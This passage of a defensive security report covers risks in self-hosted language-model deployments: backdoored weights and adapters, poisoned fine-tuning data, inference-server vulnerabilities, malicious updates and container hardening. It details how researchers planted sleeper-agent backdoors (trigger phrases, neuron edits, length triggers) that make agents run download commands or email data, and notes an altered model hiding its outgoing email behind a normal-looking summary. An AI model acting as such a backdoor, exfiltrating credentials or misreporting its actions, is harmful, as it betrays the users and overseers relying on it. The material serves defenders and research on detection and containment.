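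An attacker doesn't always need write access to the approved adapters. vLLM, a widely used inference program, has a setting that lets anyone who can send it requests load a new adapter while it is running. The setting is off by default and meant only for local development, according to a warning in vLLM's code, but Red Hat says it is not unusual to find it turned on in production systems whose settings came from a test environment. If a harmful adapter is somewhere the server can read, an attacker could load it, use it and unload it without changing an approved file. The remedy is to keep the setting off and load approved adapters only when the server starts.

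### Backdoors in the weights

Malware scanners look for harmful code, but a backdoor in the weights contains none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model has learned to behave differently under a certain condition. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much work it takes to add such a backdoor.

ProjectDiscovery researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights, on 625 conversations in which a user asks for something and the model calls a tool. Of these, 500 were normal. In the other 125, the researchers added a short greeting to the end of the user's message and replaced the correct tool call with a command to download and run a script. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. The whole project cost less than $50.

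The researchers then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The greeting triggered the harmful command in all 50 tests that included it, and the model made the right tool call in all 50 tests without it. A perfect score on 50 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which an attacker could tolerate. An earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights needed even less poisoned data. With 15 bad examples out of 1,500, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across three runs.

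The altered weights contained only the script's address. Whoever controls that address can change the script months later without touching the model. A company could find the trigger by accident during testing, see a harmless script run and dismiss it.

Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, planted a backdoor without training the model. Their method, Lazarus, changes neurons in one of the model's last layers. Each neuron computes a number from the text so far, which sets how active it is, and multiplies its own fixed pattern by that number. The model adds up the results, and the total affects which token comes next. Some neurons are almost never active, so changing them has little effect on normal answers. The researchers rewrote a few of these to become active only after a trigger, each one pushing the model towards one token of the attacker's command.

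The Lazarus attack changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, using 23 sample sessions to set the values. The model then wrote the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where it worked 51.0% of the time with 23 samples and 83.7% with 2,393. Seven neurons can produce only about seven tokens, but that is enough for a command that downloads a longer program. The damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on how much of the model the attacker changed.

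Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, worked out the core of the technique on its own in February 2026, which suggests that attackers won't need much expertise in neural networks.

*BadEngram* tested a different part of the model. Some new models store part of their learned information in large tables. For each short run of tokens in the input, the model looks up an entry, e, uses a set of weights, W, to convert it into a form it can use, and adds the result to its calculations. A gate, α, is a learned value between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model adds. In simplified form, the addition is α × W × e.

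Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, retrained only the weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that convert and gate the entries, which make up 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion weights (0.019%). They trained the model to comply with harmful requests when a meaningless string of characters was present. They trained one copy of the model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests and tested each copy on requests held back from training.

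| Model | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The figures measure how often the model really helped with a harmful request. They are well below ProjectDiscovery's 50 out of 50, but this model is more than 20 times as large and the goal was harder, since the attack had to overcome the model's safety training rather than trigger a call to a tool it already used. In a model with 14.2 million weights built for the experiment, the attack worked 96.6% of the time. When the researchers restored the clean table values or closed the gates, success fell to 0.32% or less, so the memory was carrying the backdoor.

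Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a model's files against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one, but it would miss a backdoor added before signing.

All these experiments assume that the attacker can change the weights, which means they have already got past some of the company's defences. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, thinks the talk of "sleeper agents" goes beyond the evidence, though he says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research warrants preparation. His caution is reasonable, but an attacker with write access to one storage folder can use a backdoored model to gain access to every developer's machine, which is usually worth much more. This works because the developers load the model themselves and give it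 permission to run commands.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker who can't reach the weights may still be able to reach the data a company uses to fine-tune them. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built a backdoor called MetaBackdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model wrote a command to email it to somebody else in 75% of trials. A long conversation reaches that length without anyone typing anything unusual.

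Fine-tuning a model on a company's own clean data does not always remove an existing backdoor, though many companies expect it to. MetaBackdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on them never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

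Longer training doesn't explain this. Training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples make the difference by separating two possible reasons for the German teacher's influence. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so either could be the reason. From the poisoned data alone, the model mostly learns to link the influence to the task, and the effect then doesn't appear in an ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the influence, which rules out the task and leaves only the name.

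The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a more worrying trait, cheating on graded tasks. Each example of cheating included an instruction to care only about passing the grading. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed the same.

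The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data alone did not produce it. A company that buys training examples to supplement its own usually looks for similar ones. It could fine-tune a test model on the purchased data, find nothing wrong, and create the backdoor later by mixing in its own records.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running any code they write in isolated environments, restricting outbound traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues add that companies should keep credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach and log its commands, file changes and network connections.

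Keeping credentials out of the model's reach means running its tools on a machine that has no passwords or keys. If the model needs information from a database, a separate program can hold the password, check each request and return only the result, so the model never receives a password it could leak.

A tool that does one job, such as looking up a contract by supplier name, can do much less harm than a command line, which can do anything its user can. In Red Hat's demonstration, the adapter could leak research because the email tool accepted any address. A tool that sent messages only to colleagues would have stopped the leak without affecting normal emails.

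The safest rule for outbound traffic is to block everything except a list of exceptions. Essentially the same rule stopped the upload to Beijing, even though nobody had anticipated that behaviour.

Human approval makes sense for actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the company. The reviewer has to see the exact command or message, because a backdoored model's description of it may be false. Red Hat's altered model gave the user a normal-looking summary that left out the email it was sending.

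These limits do little when the answer itself causes the harm. If an altered template makes a model give the wrong notice period for a contract, network rules can't prevent someone from believing it. For an assistant that only answers questions, checking the bundle and having people confirm important answers matter more than containment.

### The ProjectDiscovery case, step by step

Suppose a developer had used ProjectDiscovery's altered model in a coding tool on a work laptop. The loss would have happened in five steps:

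1. The trigger phrase appears in the developer's message.
2. The model writes a command to download a script from GitHub, the site where most developers share code, and run it.
3. The coding tool runs the command with the developer's permissions.
4. The script reads settings files in the project folder, where developers often keep passwords, and the private keys the developer uses to log in to other machines.
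5. The script sends them to the attacker's server.

Human approval could have stopped the attack at the third step if the developer had read the command carefully. But developers routinely download things from GitHub, and this command would have looked fairly ordinary among dozens of others.

Replacing the command line with narrower tools would also have stopped it there. But a coding agent usually has to run the project's tests, and it can also write them. An attacker who knew about the restriction could have trained the model to put the harmful command in a test file.

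Limiting the agent's network access to a list of permitted sites would have blocked the upload to the attacker's server. The list would probably have included GitHub, though, so the download would have gone ahead. A more careful attacker could also have uploaded the passwords to GitHub. To prevent that, the company could let the agent fetch code only from an internal copy of the repositories it needs.

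If the passwords and keys had been kept off the laptop, the script would have found nothing to steal at the fourth step and would have reported only the names of the machine and the user, which are worth little. This limit would have worked however the command got through and wherever the data was going, so it is the surest protection against the loss that ProjectDiscovery demonstrated. The company would also have needed the network limit to protect the source code in the project folder, which a different script could have copied.

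### What containment costs

One objection to treating a verified model as untrusted is that each limit on an agent reduces the work it can do. A coding agent needs to install packages, read documentation and test programs against real services. Many agents also work unattended for hours, which is a large part of their value, and they can't do that if they have to stop and ask for permission.

Human approval is the limit that takes the most staff time. In a service like Cohere's example, with 10 million actions a week, if one action in a hundred needed approval and each approval took 30 seconds, people would spend about 830 hours a week on it, or full-time work for about 21 employees. What they were looking for would happen perhaps 100 times in 10 million actions, so most people would soon stop reading closely.

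The other limits take much less work, because a company sets them up once and they apply to every action. A company can also often replace the access it removes, for example by providing an internal store of approved packages instead of the open internet, or a test database with invented customers instead of the real one. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping sensitive systems out of reach unless access is necessary, so a company can decide task by task. The contract assistant only needs to read contracts, and would work just as well without an internet connection or a command line.

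Some agents can't do their jobs without access that an attacker would want. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to read confidential records and send messages to outsiders. The company can let it reply only to the customer who wrote in and open only that customer's records. A backdoored model could still mislead a customer, but it couldn't send one customer's records to another.

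## The case for running inference servers as production systems

Limits on an agent stop working if an attacker takes over the software that enforces them. An outsider who can run commands on the inference server can read customers' messages even if the model has no backdoor and works as intended. Some security engineers therefore see the ordinary software around the model as the main danger, and think companies should manage it as strictly as their billing or payroll systems.

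Companies rarely neglect an inference server on purpose. An engineer installs one to try out a model and keeps the default settings, since nobody else is using it. Colleagues find it useful, somebody connects an application to it, and a few months later hundreds of employees may depend on a server with no owner and no password. By then it is a production system, meaning one that the business relies on, but it is still set up for one engineer's trial.

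Attackers can exploit this software without knowing anything about neural networks. In October 2026 the security company Check Point described two new flaws in LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway. Christopher Jess of the security firm Black Duck called them "familiar application security failures", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. Defenders also benefit from this familiarity because they have decades of practice in fixing such mistakes.

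Attackers have also used some of these flaws against real companies. In May and June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added two flaws in LiteLLM to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The backdoors that ProjectDiscovery, Microsoft and Red Hat planted in models were all experiments. Much of the other evidence about serving software comes from firms that sell protection for it and so have a reason to overstate the risk, but the software's developers accepted most of their reports and fixed the flaws.

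### What each part of the server trusts

An employee's question about a contract passes through several programs on its way to the model. Together they make up the serving stack.

| Part | What it does | What it usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks who is asking, picks a model and records usage | Anyone with a valid key may use the features it offers |
| Request interface | Receives the request and prepares its text, images or video for the model | The gateway has checked the sender, and attached files are what they appear to be |
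| Scheduler | Groups requests to keep the graphics processors busy | Every instruction has already passed the request interface's checks |
| Worker processes | Run the model, often across several processors or machines | Every message comes from the scheduler or another worker |
| Model loader | Reads the model file and puts the weights into memory | The file describes its own contents correctly, and the person loading it has permission |

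Small tools such as Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers, combine most of these parts in one program. Large deployments spread them over several machines that communicate over a network. The inner parts perform fewer checks because they rely on those made by the outer parts, so an attacker who can connect directly to an inner part may face none.

### Why several tools have no password by default

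A newly installed copy of vLLM accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Ollama does the same. vLLM began as a university research project and Ollama as a tool for personal computers, and in both settings the people who could connect had usually installed the software themselves. Requiring a password would have slowed the first try, and a company that wanted one could put its own login system in front. Developers of open-source AI software also compete mainly on speed. "Performance is king" in this community, writes Oligo Security, which has studied flaws in several of these programs.

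These reasons no longer apply once the server is on a shared network. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) warns that Ollama by default accepts connections from any network the machine is on. According to The Hacker News, the Windows version accepts them only from programs on the same computer, so Cyera's description probably fits Ollama in containers better. An engineer who tests Ollama on a laptop and then deploys it in a container could easily miss the difference.

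Even a program that accepts connections only from its own computer can be at risk. Ray, which spreads machine-learning work over many machines, tried to block requests from web browsers by checking how each browser identified itself, but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past it. Visiting a malicious website while running Ray was enough to let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-62593 and scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

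### ShadowMQ: messages between workers

The worker processes that run a large model exchange messages, which many inference programs send with the messaging library ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a convenience function that uses pickle to turn incoming bytes back into a Python object. Rebuilding the object can run code, as it can with pickled model files.

Oligo found that several inference programs used this function on network connections that required no authentication. Anyone who could connect could send a message that ran their own commands. The developers had assumed that only other worker processes would connect.

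Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Meta fixed it that October by switching to JSON, a text format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve. The code had spread because developers copied it from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

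Developers responded to the flaw in different ways. NVIDIA's version 0.18.2 checks that each message carries a code that only a holder of a shared secret can compute, and Modular replaced pickle with a safer format. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025), vLLM's developers made a new engine the default but left the flaw in the old one. A company that switches back to the old engine is therefore exposed again. In November 2025 Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched and SGLang had only partial fixes.

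A company that relied on published CVE numbers would have learned of vLLM's flaw in May 2025 but missed the copy in SGLang, which still had no number when Oligo published its findings. Blocking outside connections to the workers would have protected both programs, whether or not anyone had announced a flaw.

### CVE-2026-22778: an error message and a video

Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that an attacker can't tell where to aim. A flaw in vLLM weakened this protection. When someone sent vLLM a broken image, the image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, estimates that the leaked address cut the number of positions an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight.

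The second mistake was in a video decoder that vLLM relied on. An attacker could send a link to a malicious video, which vLLM would fetch and pass to the decoder. The decoder would then write past the end of its allocated memory, which could let the attacker run commands on the server.

GitLab's advisory gives the flaw a severity of 9.8. It affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only on servers that run a video model, so a server that ran only the text-based contract assistant would not have been affected. Requiring a key did not fully protect vulnerable servers, because one route into vLLM processed requests before checking the key. The day after disclosure, CISA knew of no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack, according to the flaw's CVE record (MITRE, 2026).

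### Bleeding Llama: a model file with a false size

Ollama can compress models that users upload. The model file records the size of each block of weights, and versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 relied on that figure without checking it against the actual data. An attacker could upload a small file with a very large recorded block size. Ollama would then read past the end of the real data into adjacent memory and save everything it read in the new model. The attacker could use Ollama's built-in feature for publishing models to send the result to their own server.

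Attackers could use CVE-2026-7482, a flaw with a severity score of 9.1, to steal memory that could include other users' conversations and the keys to outside services. Cyera, which found the flaw, says the attack took three requests and no password.

Checking approved models would not have prevented this attack, because the attacker supplies a new file and asks the server to convert it. The file doesn't need to contain any code. Letting only the approval process upload and publish models would have been enough to prevent the attack, and ordinary users of an assistant need neither feature.

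*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama's developers released the fix on 25 February 2026, about ten weeks before Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. A company that updated Ollama every month would have had the fix before attackers could read about the flaw.

### LiteLLM: flaws in the gateway

LiteLLM gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers, so it holds the keys to all the providers a company uses. It checks each request by looking up the sender's key in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the submitted key directly into the database query, so an attacker without a valid key could write part of the query and read the database. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* gives a severity of 9.3 and says an attacker may also have been able to change the data.

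The second flaw on CISA's list, CVE-2026-42271, was in a feature for testing a connection to an outside tool. The feature accepted a command for starting the tool and ran it on the gateway. Any user with a key could run commands this way, even with the fewest permissions. The Hacker News (2026) gives the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7, and the severity as 8.7.

At first, only insiders seemed able to exploit this LiteLLM flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker could exploit it without the key by also using a flaw in Starlette, a web library inside LiteLLM. CISA has confirmed that attackers exploited the LiteLLM flaw but has not described the attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether they used the two flaws together.

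### Newer flaws

Obsidian Security found three more flaws in LiteLLM that together let a default low-privilege account take over the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian rated the combination 9.9. One of the two flaws that Check Point described in October let ordinary users change the gateway's central settings, and the other could send provider keys to an attacker's server. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* lists their severities as 8.7 and 5.3.

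OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes an SGLang debugging interface that accepted instructions without a password and could run an attacker's code within the scheduler. The interface is dangerous only if somebody has turned it on. NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that an attacker broke into the company through SGLang in November, but The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company had not identified the flaw by CVE number.

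| Flaw | Where | Affected versions | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30165 (ShadowMQ) | vLLM workers | Those running the old V0 engine | 8.0 | Use the V1 engine |
| CVE-2025-23254 (ShadowMQ) | TensorRT-LLM workers | Before 0.18.2 | 8.8 | 0.18.2 |
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM request interface | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 9.8 | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-7482 (Bleeding Llama) | Ollama model loader | Before 0.17.1 | 9.1 | 0.17.1 |
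| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM gateway | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 9.3 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM gateway | 1.74.2 to before 1.83.7 | 8.7 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 | LiteLLM gateway | Before 1.83.9 | 8.7 and 5.3 | 1.83.9 |
| Obsidian's chain of three | LiteLLM gateway | Before 1.83.14-stable | 9.9 | 1.83.14-stable |
| CVE-2026-111391 | SGLang scheduler | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | 9.2 | Keep the debugging interface off |

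The severity scores are only a rough guide. They come from two editions of the scoring system, and raters can disagree about the same flaw. Meta's original ShadowMQ flaw, for example, has scores of both 6.3 and 9.3. Even the lowest-scoring flaw here could expose a company's provider keys.

### Malicious updates

Updates fix flaws, but an update can itself be malicious. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public store from which most Python programmers install software. Both versions were available for about 40 minutes. They searched the machine they were installed on for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran on its own software and that had already been compromised.

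The altered versions reached people who installed LiteLLM without naming a version, or whose other software did so for them. LiteLLM's official container image specified exact versions of its components and was unaffected. Researchers at Hudson Rock later linked a stolen 153 GB archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

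The second attack came on 21 October, after LiteLLM had begun signing its container images and allowing only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, to publish releases. But the company had temporarily widened release rights that week so that two engineers could send out fixes every day, IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. The attacker used login tokens stolen from three engineers to make the release process build a signed, malicious version, 1.107.0, from a lookalike repository.

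LiteLLM believes the tokens came from the logs of its own internal gateway, which was open to the internet. The gateway recorded responses from Anthropic's Claude Code, which sometimes included an engineer's GitHub token. LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got in through a recently patched flaw in the gateway. If so, LiteLLM, which makes the gateway software, had been slow to update its own copy.

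### What production treatment means

An inventory should list every inference server and gateway, with its version, the models it runs and a named owner. When the vLLM flaw became public, a company with such a list could have found its video models within minutes. The list also has to cover software inside other products. TechRadar warns that many tools include LiteLLM, so a company can run it without having chosen to install it.

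The next step is to require authentication on every interface, including those only engineers use. A proxy, a program that receives requests and passes on the permitted ones, can require a login and allow only ordinary questions to the model. This would have kept outsiders from exploiting Bleeding Llama and closed the route that bypassed vLLM's key check. An employee with a valid login could still have sent the malicious video, so the patch is still necessary. The proxy needs patches too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* describes flaws disclosed in November 2026 in NGINX, a web server that companies often use as a proxy.

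Companies should close internal ports, the numbered network entrances through which schedulers and workers communicate, to all machines except those that need them. Closed ports would have kept outsiders from exploiting ShadowMQ or reaching SGLang's debugging interface. Of the practices here, this one probably takes the least work, since it requires a few network rules, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

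Patch deadlines would have limited exposure to the LiteLLM flaws. Version 1.83.7 fixes both of the flaws on CISA's list, so a company that upgraded promptly for the first was also safe from the second. It would probably have been protected from the flaws Check Point found too, because version 1.83.9 fixes those and LiteLLM had already reached 1.83.14 in early May, five months before Check Point published.

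Test systems should be separate from live ones and hold no real customer data or live credentials. The Ray flaw mainly threatened developers' machines, and the damage depended on what an attacker could reach from there. Separation also makes it less likely that a setting meant for testing, such as SGLang's debugging interface or vLLM's option to load new adapters on request, ends up enabled on a live server.

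A second engineer should review each change to a live server, including changes to settings and component versions. In March, an unpinned installation of LiteLLM changed the software without anyone deciding to change it. A list of exact versions would have prevented that, and a reviewer can see when the list changes. Automatic updates bypass this review. The Hacker News reports that Ollama's Windows updater did not check an update's signature before installing it, so an attacker who controlled the update server's replies could install their own program. In May 2026, the advice was to turn automatic updates off.

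Engineers also need a tested way to restore an earlier release of the model and software together, because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different inference software. vLLM addressed ShadowMQ by moving to a new engine. If answers got worse after that change, a hurried engineer might restore the old engine and reintroduce the flaw. Rolling LiteLLM back from 1.83.7 to 1.83.6 would reopen both flaws on CISA's list. The company should record which combinations of model, software and settings it has tested, and mark the ones it must never restore.

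Logs can show whether an attacker got in before the patch. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's statement on the database flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer advise companies whose gateway was open to an untrusted network to check their past database queries, which they can do only if they kept them. In the October attack, the logs contained login tokens, and the attacker deleted records of the release process. Logs should therefore leave out passwords and tokens, and a copy should go to a system that the server's own accounts can't edit.

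An incident plan should name the person who can take the server offline and should list every credential the server holds. Installing a patch doesn't make a stolen password safe, so Cyera and LiteLLM both tell affected companies to replace their credentials. After the March attack, this meant replacing cloud keys, database passwords and cluster management tokens. A company without a list would have had to work out which credentials to replace while an attacker might already be using them.

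Authentication and closed ports would have stopped outsiders in most of these cases, so a company with little time should start with them. None of these practices would reveal a backdoor in a model, because a well-run server runs an altered model as reliably as a clean one.

### Whether serving software changes too fast for these rules

Engineers who run models often object that production rules are meant for software that changes more slowly. They are right that updates shouldn't have to wait for a monthly committee. New models may need the latest version of vLLM or SGLang, which both release new versions frequently. Waiting would put the company behind on models and leave it running software with known flaws for longer, since the remedy for nearly every flaw described here was a newer version.

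How soon attackers exploit a flaw varies widely. LiteLLM's developers published their advisory on the database flaw on 20 April 2026, after releasing the fix. Within days, attackers were reading tables of sensitive data, according to research by the security firm Sysdig, reported in SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 8 May, 18 days after the advisory, and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act. A company that waited for CISA's warning would have acted only after the attacks had begun. The second LiteLLM flaw also became public in April, but CISA did not list it until June.

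Most organisations are slower than that. Paubox reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose to 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of software, and teams that run AI may be faster or slower. A team that took 43 days would have left LiteLLM's database open for weeks after the first attacks.

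In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to decide how urgently to fix each flaw by asking whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. It also warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy. Paubox reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next planned upgrade. The order doesn't bind private companies, but FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026.

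The malicious LiteLLM releases are a reason not to install every new version immediately. The first pair was available for about 40 minutes and the second release for about two and a half hours. A company that waited one day before installing any new version would have avoided both and could still have met a three-day deadline. Two incidents are limited evidence for a rule, and a better-hidden release could stay available longer, but waiting a day does little harm.

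Engineers can often reduce the risk while they test a patch. LiteLLM users who couldn't upgrade could block the feature that ran commands, and Ollama users could close its port to outsiders. The test can be a short automatic run through a few hundred questions with known answers to check that the contract assistant still works, and a second engineer could approve the update the same day.

Engineers don't need all of this to try out a new model. They can install whatever version the model requires on a separate machine with no confidential data, and the company can shut that machine down after a fixed period unless somebody takes responsibility for it. The full rules should apply as soon as a colleague's work depends on the server.

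## How much a model container should be allowed to do

Passwords and patches will keep many intruders out of an inference server, but some will still get in, as one did at NEAR AI in November. What an intruder can do next depends mostly on the permissions of the container the server runs in.

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs a break-in from the records of Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. Cloud credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package landed inside an inference container. The container already had permission to request the credentials, and the attacker didn't use a published flaw or break out of the container.

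### What a container isolates and what it shares

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files and devices. On Linux it gives each container its own files, network address and list of running programs, and engineers can cap each container's memory and processor time. A program in the contract assistant's container normally can't see the payroll program on the same machine or open its files.

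However, all the containers on a machine share the same kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, as a separate computer would, but a container is isolated only by rules that the shared kernel enforces. If the kernel has a flaw, a program in one container may be able to take over the whole machine. Engineers can also turn off most of these rules individually, and an intruder can then escape the container without exploiting a flaw.

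### Why model containers get extra rights

A model server needs a graphics card, and the card's driver runs in the host's kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program on the host, connects the card and the matching driver files to each container as it starts. Sharma and Sedai say that machines with graphics cards run containers in privileged mode out of "architectural necessity". This mode turns off most of the kernel's restrictions on a container. Their claim is fair for containers that install drivers or manage the cards. A container that only serves a model can usually get its card from the toolkit without privileged mode, but an engineer who can't get the card to work may turn the mode on to clear the error.

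A large model's worker processes, usually one per GPU, exchange data through shared memory. Docker gives a container only 64 MB of it by default. A common shortcut is to let the container use the host's shared memory, but the container may then be able to read data that other programs have left there.

Weights are also too big to pack conveniently into a container, so engineers store them on an attached disk, which often holds every model the company has. If the server downloads its own models, it may need an access token for the repository. An engineer in a hurry may reuse a personal token that can upload as well as download.

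According to Sharma and Sedai, a single inference container can expose credentials for the cluster, the systems that build and store software, and the company's cloud account. They also found that 51% of the program identities in production were completely inactive. A company could remove most of those without disrupting its work.

### What an intruder gains from each permission

A model container can answer questions about contracts without running as root, the Linux user that can do anything. Root has fewer powers inside a container, but by default the host's kernel still treats it as the same user as root outside. An intruder running as root can change any of the container's own files, and one who escapes the container will usually control the host as well.

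Privileged mode gives the container access to every device on the machine, including the disk that holds the host's files. An intruder who is already root in the container then faces very few barriers to taking control of the host.

A host mount makes one of the host's folders visible inside the container, and the danger depends on which folder it is. If the mount covers the host's whole disk and the container can write to it, an intruder can add a program that the host will run later. A small folder can be just as dangerous if it contains the socket that controls the container software, because anyone who can use that socket can start a new container with any permissions.

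If the model directory is writable, an intruder can tamper with the model, and the change survives a restart. Checking the company's signature would catch the tampering only when a server next loads the files.

Kubernetes puts a service account token into each container unless engineers turn this off. With the token, an intruder can make requests to the cluster's control system and do whatever the account is allowed to do. The rights to create containers and to read secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, are more valuable to an intruder than they look. The intruder can use the first to create a privileged container and the second to collect other programs' credentials.

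Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed address that only their own machines can reach. It provides each machine with information about itself and temporary credentials for the cloud account. Containers on the machine can often reach the service too, so an intruder in a container can obtain the machine's credentials, which usually grant more access than the container's own. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends either a firewall rule or the newer version of Amazon's service, which requires an extra step before it returns credentials. The firewall rule is safer because an intruder running their own code in the container may be able to complete the extra step, which stops attackers who can only trick a program into fetching an address.

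Outbound network access lets an intruder download tools, receive instructions and send out whatever they find. An inference server needs very little of it, because it returns each response over the same connection as the request.

### A loose and a tight configuration

Suppose the contract assistant runs on one machine and only has to read one model and answer requests from the company's gateway. An engineer in a hurry might choose the loose settings below, but the assistant would work just as well with the tight ones.

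| Setting | Loose | Tight | What the tight setting requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Root | An ordinary user that can't gain more rights | Model files which that user can read |
| Privileged mode | On | Off, with root's special powers removed | The toolkit, to connect the graphics card |
| Graphics cards | Every card in the machine | Only the cards the model uses | A fixed number of cards for each model |
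| Host files | The host's whole disk | None | A separate storage volume for the model |
| Model directory | Every model the company has, writable | One approved model, read-only | A separate process that installs new versions |
| Other files | Writable | Read-only, except for a small temporary folder | Room for temporary files, which disappear on restart |
| Shared memory | The host's | A private area of fixed size | Enough space for the workers to exchange data |
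| Service account token | Present, and able to read secrets | Absent | Nothing, since the server never needs to contact the cluster's control system |
| Metadata service | Reachable | Blocked | Nothing, since the server doesn't use the cloud account |
| Download token | Can read and upload all the company's models | None | The approval process to download models instead |
| Outbound network | Open | Only the system that collects logs | All software installed before the container starts |

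Suppose an attacker uses a remote code execution flaw to run commands in the container. With the loose settings, the attacker is root in a privileged container and can read the host's disk, including the data and credentials of every other container on the machine. The attacker can also use the service account token to get more passwords, and the shared model directory to alter models on servers they haven't broken into.

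With the tight settings, the attacker is an ordinary user in a container that holds one public model and an empty folder. The attacker can still read questions and contract pages as they pass through memory, change answers until the next restart and use the graphics card. Blocking outbound traffic doesn't fully protect the contract pages, because an attacker who can send requests to the server can make it include stolen text in its replies.

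The tight settings would also have made the attack in Microsoft's 86-second case much harder. Inference servers often install packages while they are running, and Sharma and Sedai say this happens so often that security teams learned to ignore it. A server with read-only files and no outbound network can't install packages this way. Even if the malicious package had been in the container from the start, the request to the metadata service would still have failed.

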